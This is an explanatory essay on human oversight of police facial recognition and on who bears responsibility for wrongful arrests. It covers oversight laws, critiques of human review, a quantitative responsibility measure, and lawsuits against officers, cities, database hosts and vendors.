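| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, two people unless exempt | Yes | Arguably | From December 2027 |
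| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | For sensitive data, with exceptions | Involvement must be "meaningful" | No | Now |
| Detroit settlement | Not the main aim | Training | Yes, before a line-up or arrest | Until 2028 |
| Indiana's line-up law | Not the main aim | No | Yes, before a line-up | Now |
| Washington state | Yes | Training and authority | Yes, for probable cause | Now |

### Ben Green's criticism

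Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these are based on a mistake. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

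Green objects that human oversight policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by offering a safeguard that doesn't work. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

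Experiments with faces support only part of his first objection. Volunteers caught 79% of the hardest false matches, which is far from reliable, but Daniel would rather have them than nobody. An imperfect reviewer is still useful if the rest of the system stays the same.

His second objection is that the rest of the system doesn't stay the same when a reviewer is added. If a force lowers its threshold because a reviewer will check the results, and false matches become ten times as common, the reviewer has to catch nine in ten of them to get back to the number of errors the stricter threshold would have produced with no reviewer. Something like this may have happened with Britain's Police National Database. Police chiefs went back to a lower threshold that they knew was more biased, and the Home Office defended the system by pointing to the two people who look at each match.

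Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that bad oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. They propose better oversight, with several layers of people who watch the system over time as well as case by case, and they recommend treating oversight as one part of managing risk. The AI Act arguably treats it this way too, since it also requires suppliers to manage risks, check their data and declare how accurate their systems are.

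Johann Laux, one of their co-authors, developed a related reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), where he argues that the law should treat overseers as people who may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and constrain them as constitutions constrain officials. Among other things, overseers should have to give reasons, decide collectively and serve limited terms, and others should be able to review their work. Independent reviewers whose errors are counted would fit this scheme, but two colleagues who click "confirm" on the same screen would not.

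These replies work only if somebody checks whether the improved oversight catches more mistakes, as Green asks. The weaker part of his proposal is public approval. A city council can decide whether it wants cameras on its streets, but it may be no better than a police force at interpreting a study of false matches, and a frightened public might approve a bad system.

A regulator could demand the evidence without a vote by requiring each force to test its reviewers every year on pairs of faces already known to match or not, and to publish the results. Britain's planned watchdog might be able to do this, but in November William Webster was still asking who would judge whether each technology works.

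## Who is responsible when the joint decision is wrong?

Many people can contribute to one wrongful arrest. In Robert Dillon's case, an officer photographed a screen, a sergeant from another force ran the search, a third agency hosted the database, a detective applied for a warrant and a judge signed it. Asking who was responsible can mean four different things, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take from philosophy:

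- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as a detective's duty to investigate.
- Causal responsibility is how much someone contributed to the outcome.
- Moral responsibility is whether someone deserves blame for it.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is whether a court can punish someone or make them pay.

The answers are often different people. The judge helped cause Dillon's arrest by signing the warrant, but hardly deserves blame if the police withheld the important facts. The software was also a cause, but *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) treats AI systems as having no agency. Blaming only the software would leave nobody who has to explain the mistake or compensate Dillon.

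### How much does the person change the result?

Douer and Meyer, who are engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure causal responsibility by how well someone could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. If the prediction would always be right, the person contributed nothing of her own. Their formula is:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final action, such as stopping a man or letting him walk on. Y is everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(Z) is how uncertain the action is to someone who hasn't seen the machine's output, and H(Z|Y) is how uncertain it still is to someone who has. For a yes-or-no action with probability p of a yes:

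H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 if the action is certain and 1 if yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose face-matching software reports a match for half of the pairs it compares, and an operator gives the final answer on every pair. She rejects 5% of the software's matches and reports a match for 5% of the pairs it rejected. Half of her answers are then also matches, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the software's answer can predict hers correctly 95% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.29, so she scores 0.29. An operator who overrules 30% of the software's matches and 30% of its rejections scores 0.88.

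Douer and Meyer applied the measure to weapons that detect possible targets and involve a person in the decision to fire. They found that the person's share is often low, even when he has a major part in the process, and concluded that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. His share may be low because he depends on the machine for all his information, or because the machine is so much better at recognising targets that he would be foolish to overrule it often.

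In later laboratory experiments, the same researchers had people classify items with help from systems of varying quality. The responsibility predicted by the researchers' model correlated strongly with both the amount people took on, measured from their choices, and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task but had a very good system. They overruled it too often, and so took on more responsibility than was good for their results. Volunteers in the face-matching experiments made the same mistake when they overturned correct verdicts.

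In another of their experiments, people worked in pairs, with one doing the task and the other watching. Those doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system instead of their own limits, while those watching took too little account of the system's abilities when judging the other person's responsibility. In police work, managers and juries are also observers, so they may blame an operator for a mistake even when trusting the software was reasonable.

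A serious objection to the measure is that random departures from the software's recommendations also raise the score. An operator who ignored the faces and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. An operator who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0, because her answers would be perfectly predictable from its recommendations. Like an override rate, the score measures a person's influence on the result, not the quality of her judgement.

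The score also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose officers in Western Australia's trial had rejected 5% of the 292 alerts. If we count all 1.38 million faces, their score would be about 0.02, because nobody made a decision about the people who didn't trigger an alert. Even if they had rejected half the alerts, it would be only about 0.14. If we count only the alerts, the software's answer is always "match", so knowing it doesn't help predict the officers' decisions, and they would score 1 at either rejection rate. (This assumes that the similarity scores don't help predict their decisions either.) A police force and a critic could therefore publish different scores from the same trial as proof that human control was present or absent.

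Finally, the score is an average over many cases, so it can't show who caused a particular arrest. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without a person's action. Officers stop someone only if a reviewer accepts the alert, so by this test the reviewer is a cause of every wrongful stop, even if she scores 0.02. The manager who chose the threshold is also a cause if a stricter one would have prevented the alert. These causes don't have to add up to 100%, but a court that divides damages between several defendants must set shares that do.

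### Is anyone to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could have known about and controlled. If an ordinary machine goes wrong, either the manufacturer built it badly or the operator misused it. But neither can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

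Facial recognition fits this argument only partly. Engineers can measure how often an algorithm picks out the wrong person, even though they could not have predicted that it would pick out Robert Dillon. A drug company can't predict which patient will suffer a side effect either, but we still expect it to warn doctors about the risk. We can also reasonably expect police to check each match if they know that some will be false.

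There could still be a gap in responsibility even if everyone behaved well. A skilled reviewer might accept a match to an innocent man who looks almost identical to the suspect, and a careful detective might find other evidence that points to him. Nobody would deserve blame for his arrest, but he would still have lost his freedom. A government could close part of this gap by compensating people like him without requiring proof of fault.

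The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. She called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human operator may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled them into thinking it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

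A live facial recognition operator could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for errors she had limited power to prevent. Other people choose her software, threshold and watchlist, and largely determine how long she has to decide. If she accepts a false match, her employer can truthfully say that she made the decision.

### Who had control?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system, largely with autonomous weapons in mind. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people using it and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and knows that others could rightly hold them responsible for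 its effects.

Here, "the system" includes people and rules as well as software. To meet the tracking condition, the investigation in Dillon's case had to respond when the restaurant manager called the suspect a regular customer. By the ACLU's account, it didn't, so it failed the condition even though a human made every decision after the search.

Tracing responsibility is more complicated. If nobody taught the detective what "93% match" meant, whoever should have trained him is partly responsible. But he didn't need to understand the algorithm to know that a regular customer probably lives nearby.

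The strongest argument against excusing detectives as crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over, is that a trained officer with time to investigate does have control. Scott O'Connell had more than seven months between receiving Dillon's name and applying for a warrant. He had the suspect's phone number, and nothing forced him to seek an arrest. If the allegations that he left out contrary evidence are true, blaming him is quite different from blaming an operator who had five seconds to compare two faces.

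An officer's responsibility for a mistaken arrest depends on whether he actually had proper training and enough time. A detective with 60 open cases and a manager who rewards arrests has less control than his job description suggests. Even a detective with plenty of time isn't the only person responsible, because others could also have prevented the arrest.

### Osorio and the detective

In November 2026, an American federal judge considered whether a detective could be personally liable for trusting facial recognition. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused. The bank's cameras got a clear view of his face.

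*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detailed account of the ruling on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer then searched a still from the video. The software linked it to a custody photograph and to a picture on a Facebook profile in another name. The record doesn't show why Kilmer decided that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the custody photograph. Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, hairstyles, features and complexions differed.

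Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the photograph with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that the men matched, but he didn't mention facial recognition. Based on the complaint, police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, on 9 January 2025. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024.) He was in custody until 24 January and had to go to Kentucky to face the charges. Prosecutors dropped them permanently in May, after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the suspect was at the bank.

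Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case in his favour from the written claims alone, before either side had gathered evidence. He argued that Osorio had no valid claim. He also invoked qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time.

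Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. He ruled that the Constitution doesn't let police arrest someone based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech quotes him.

Kilmer had a warrant, which is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. According to Diario Judicial, the defence fails if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the court to obtain the warrant, and there would otherwise have been no probable cause. Kilmer's document described the crime but, apart from the supposed match, gave no reason to think that Osorio had committed it.

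Florence's police policy prohibited officers from treating a facial recognition result as probable cause without further investigation. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, the state department responsible for policing, likewise describes a result as an investigative lead. Meredith thought Kilmer should have known from the Florence policy not to rely on the software alone. An officer who breaks a police policy doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, but he will find it harder to say he didn't know about the risk.

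Kilmer cited an earlier case in which officers' failure to verify information did not by itself amount to false arrest. Meredith replied that the information in that case came from an FBI file and that nobody claimed the officer had misled the judge. He considered it much worse to do nothing to corroborate an AI result.

On immunity, Kilmer pointed out that no earlier case had held that relying only on facial recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that Osorio didn't need one, because earlier rulings had established that police can't base probable cause on unreliable evidence or get an arrest through recklessly false statements. He also thought the violation was obvious enough for any reasonable officer to recognise without a similar precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, then tells a judge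 that he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that facial recognition was probably more reliable than the toy, but said that trusting either without question was much the same.

The comparison is exaggerated, because a high-scoring match from a small gallery can be strong evidence, while a Magic 8 Ball's answer is no evidence at all. The ruling is more persuasive about what Kilmer allegedly hid. If he had disclosed that software had suggested Osorio, the judge considering the warrant could have asked how reliable the match was and what else police knew.

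The ruling is preliminary, and Meredith had to assume at this stage that Osorio's claims were true. He allowed Osorio to add an allegation that Kilmer had misled the court deliberately or recklessly. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith gave him 14 days to answer the revised claims and said the evidence might still entitle him to immunity later. Other federal judges don't have to follow the decision, but lawyers for people in Osorio's position will cite it.

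### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In August 2025, another federal judge reached the opposite result in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who prepared her arrest warrant. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest troubling but dismissed the case because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Ed White's news article *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The officer also wasn't immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

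The main difference from Osorio's case seems to be that the carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up. In the experiment with look-alikes, a witness's choice was fairly weak evidence when the software had searched a large gallery, but it may still be enough to protect an officer legally. If other courts follow Levy, a detective who wants to avoid being sued has a good reason to hold a line-up after a search, but much less reason to find out where the suspect was.

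Dillon's case falls between the two. A witness picked him, as in Woodruff's case, but the ACLU also accuses O'Connell of deliberately leaving out facts he knew. The ACLU argues in its complaint that no reasonable judge who saw all of those facts would have found probable cause. O'Connell's lawyers can answer that the manager was 100% sure of her choice, so the most damaging omission may be her remark about a regular customer, which casts doubt on that choice.

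### The supervisor and the city

American cities don't automatically have to pay when their officers violate someone's constitutional rights. The victim usually has to show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its officers caused the violation. Jason Killinger is trying to show this in Reno, Nevada. His case also involves a supervisor who took part in the decision.

In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system matched Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Richard Jager, a new police officer, phoned his sergeant, Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the match and the documents. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, DeSantis told Jager to arrest Killinger so police could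 check his fingerprints. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing department.

In January 2026, Jager testified that he took full responsibility for an arrest that should never have happened, because nothing had corroborated the match. This was honourable, and he did have the licence in front of him. But he had also asked for help and followed his sergeant's instruction. He said he had made possibly hundreds of similar arrests in line with police policy, though the force had no policy on facial recognition. Accepting that the newest officer was fully responsible makes it easy to overlook the sergeant and the city, as Elish would have predicted.

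Killinger's lawyers want a judge to find the city liable without a trial. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, support them. They argue that the city is liable because it didn't teach officers what a similarity score means. A policing expert hired by Killinger's side also argues that the arrest would have been illegal under Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man. If so, the officers needed training in trespass law as well as in facial recognition.

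Police also relied on a private system whose accuracy they seem not to have checked. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers considered it so reliable that they asked the casino for help identifying suspects. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, but a former guard swore that the share was closer to half and that employees joked about it. The guard also described constant pressure to make arrests. The casino has settled with Killinger. Before acting on a company's alerts, a police force could reasonably ask to see its records of false alerts.

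When two police forces share the work, each can blame the other. Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* reports that Lipps accuses Fargo of failing to train and supervise officers who use the technology. But an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search. West Fargo can say it only supplied a lead, and Fargo can say it relied on that lead. The sending force should at least have to state which picture it searched, and the receiving force should have to check the lead before asking for a warrant.

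### "A people problem"

Dillon is also suing officers from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The office didn't investigate or arrest him, but it has run the database used in the search since 2001. The database now holds about 15 million custody photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs, and it uses algorithms from Idemia. 221 local, state and federal agencies have access to it.

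The office says in its defence, according to Biometric Update, that search results "are never 'matches'" and that police must investigate independently. It blames failures to do so on "a people problem". This is a reasonable defence against the claim that Pinellas should have investigated Dillon itself. The office can't follow up every lead for 221 agencies, and it probably knew nothing about the manager's evidence or Dillon's scar.

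However, the people who run the database decide who can search it, what training users need, and what happens to an agency that misuses it. They can probably influence whether results come with a minimum score or a warning. If they think it is wrong to call a result a match, they could stop users from receiving anything that looks like one, such as an unexplained percentage.

As the host, Pinellas is also well placed to notice patterns of wrongful arrests. Police in the Jacksonville area have now wrongly arrested at least three people after facial recognition searches. After such an arrest, Pinellas could suspend an agency's access until the agency changed its procedures. Its moral responsibility grows each time it learns of another such arrest and changes nothing. But Dillon will probably find it harder to win in court against Pinellas than against O'Connell, because O'Connell made the decisions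 that led directly to Dillon's arrest.

### Can the vendor be liable?

Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail in the St. Louis area, has added Amazon Web Services to his lawsuit against the police, claiming that its facial recognition software, Rekognition, was defective. The picture police searched was blurry and taken from above, and the suspect was wearing a hood and a medical mask. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that the software returned candidates anyway, including Gatlin, though nothing else had connected him to the attack.

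AWS replied that its terms of service prohibit police from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. It said it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement, so it doesn't know how police in St. Louis used the software. That policy is sensible, since most people wouldn't want a technology company reading police files, but it makes it hard for AWS to tell when a police force breaks its terms. If AWS can't enforce the ban, the ban may protect the company in court more than it protects suspects.

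To make AWS pay, Gatlin will probably have to show that a fault in the product contributed to his time in jail. He could argue that the software should have refused to search such a poor picture. AWS could answer that police misused it and then mishandled the line-up. Police searched a regional system whose manual warned that it needed high-quality pictures, so the detectives could have known better. The warning helps any vendor or host accused of hiding the system's limits, but it doesn't settle whether the software should have returned names at all.

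Vendors are most clearly responsible for problems that only they know about. If a company learned that a software update had doubled the number of false matches and didn't tell its customers, even a careful police force could do little about it. But if the company sold an accurate algorithm and reported its test results honestly, and a detective ignored them, most of the blame would lie with the detective and his force.

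### Which records would prove it?

Each person or organisation involved in a joint decision can claim that someone else made the mistake, and an outsider can test that claim only if the right records exist.

| Who | What they could have done | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reject the match, or pass it on with reasons for doubt | The picture searched, the full candidate list with scores, her answer and how long she took |
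| Detective | Look for evidence for and against the suspect, and tell the judge about both | Notes of every call and check, the warrant application, video of the line-up |
| Supervisor | Ask what corroborated the match, and refuse the arrest if nothing did | Messages, recorded calls, reasons for approval |
| Police force | Train and test staff, allow enough time, act on earlier mistakes | Training and test results, workloads, complaints, reviews of past cases |
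| Database host | Restrict access, explain results, suspend agencies that misuse them | Search logs, settings on the day, user agreements, suspensions |
| Vendor | Test the software, warn customers about its limits, enforce its terms | Software version, test reports, manuals, reports of known faults |

Records are especially useful when they capture what happened before anyone knew the outcome. The victim in Gatlin's case eventually picked him from a line-up. A written report could have recorded only that choice, but an officer's body camera filmed the procedure. The video showed the victim leaning towards another man, then wavering, until an officer encouraged him to think about details such as complexion and clothing. Gatlin's lawyer obtained the recording, and in February 2024 a judge threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

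A note the reviewer writes after an innocent man's release will also reflect what she has learned since. A time-stamped record of her first answer and the two faces she saw would let someone else judge whether the mistake was understandable.

Records can also be missing because someone prevented them from being written. In Reno, a detective watched video of the banned man and concluded that he wasn't Killinger. According to court records cited by Biometric Update, someone ordered her not to write a report. Exposing such a case would take a rule that any officer who finds a wrongful arrest must record it and tell the prosecutor, with protection for officers who do. A log of facial recognition searches would not have revealed it.

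Police can also hide their use of facial recognition. In an Ohio murder case, they didn't disclose it to the judge who issued a search warrant. They found a gun that they said was the murder weapon, but a trial judge excluded it because of the omission, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Prosecutors appealed. Excluding evidence gives police a strong reason to disclose that use, but it can help a guilty defendant and does nothing for an innocent person whom police search and never charge.

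Disclosing that AI was involved may not be enough either. In late 2026, an Arizona court commissioner released a man suspected of drunk driving because he couldn't tell how much of the arrest report a generative AI tool had written. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* explains that the report carried a notice that it was based solely on the officer's account, but that account wasn't attached. Prosecutors later charged the man. Similarly, a note that "a trained examiner confirmed the result" of a face match doesn't show whether the examiner reached her own conclusion or went along with the software.

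Keeping better records means storing facial images of more people, many of them innocent. British Transport Police normally delete biometric data within 24 hours, which protects passers-by but gives someone who was wrongly stopped very little time to complain. In London in 2026, only about one face in 1,600 triggered an alert, so the force could keep the image pairs from those alerts for a few months and delete all other facial images immediately. Only an auditor or the person stopped would have access to the stored pairs, not investigators.

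Detailed logs can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If a log shows that an operator spent two seconds on a false match, an investigator who sees nothing else will tend to blame her. She looks much less careless if staffing records show that her employer gave her 130 alerts an hour, as happened at the Cannes film festival. The force should therefore have to keep and disclose records of its own decisions for as long as it does the operator's logs.
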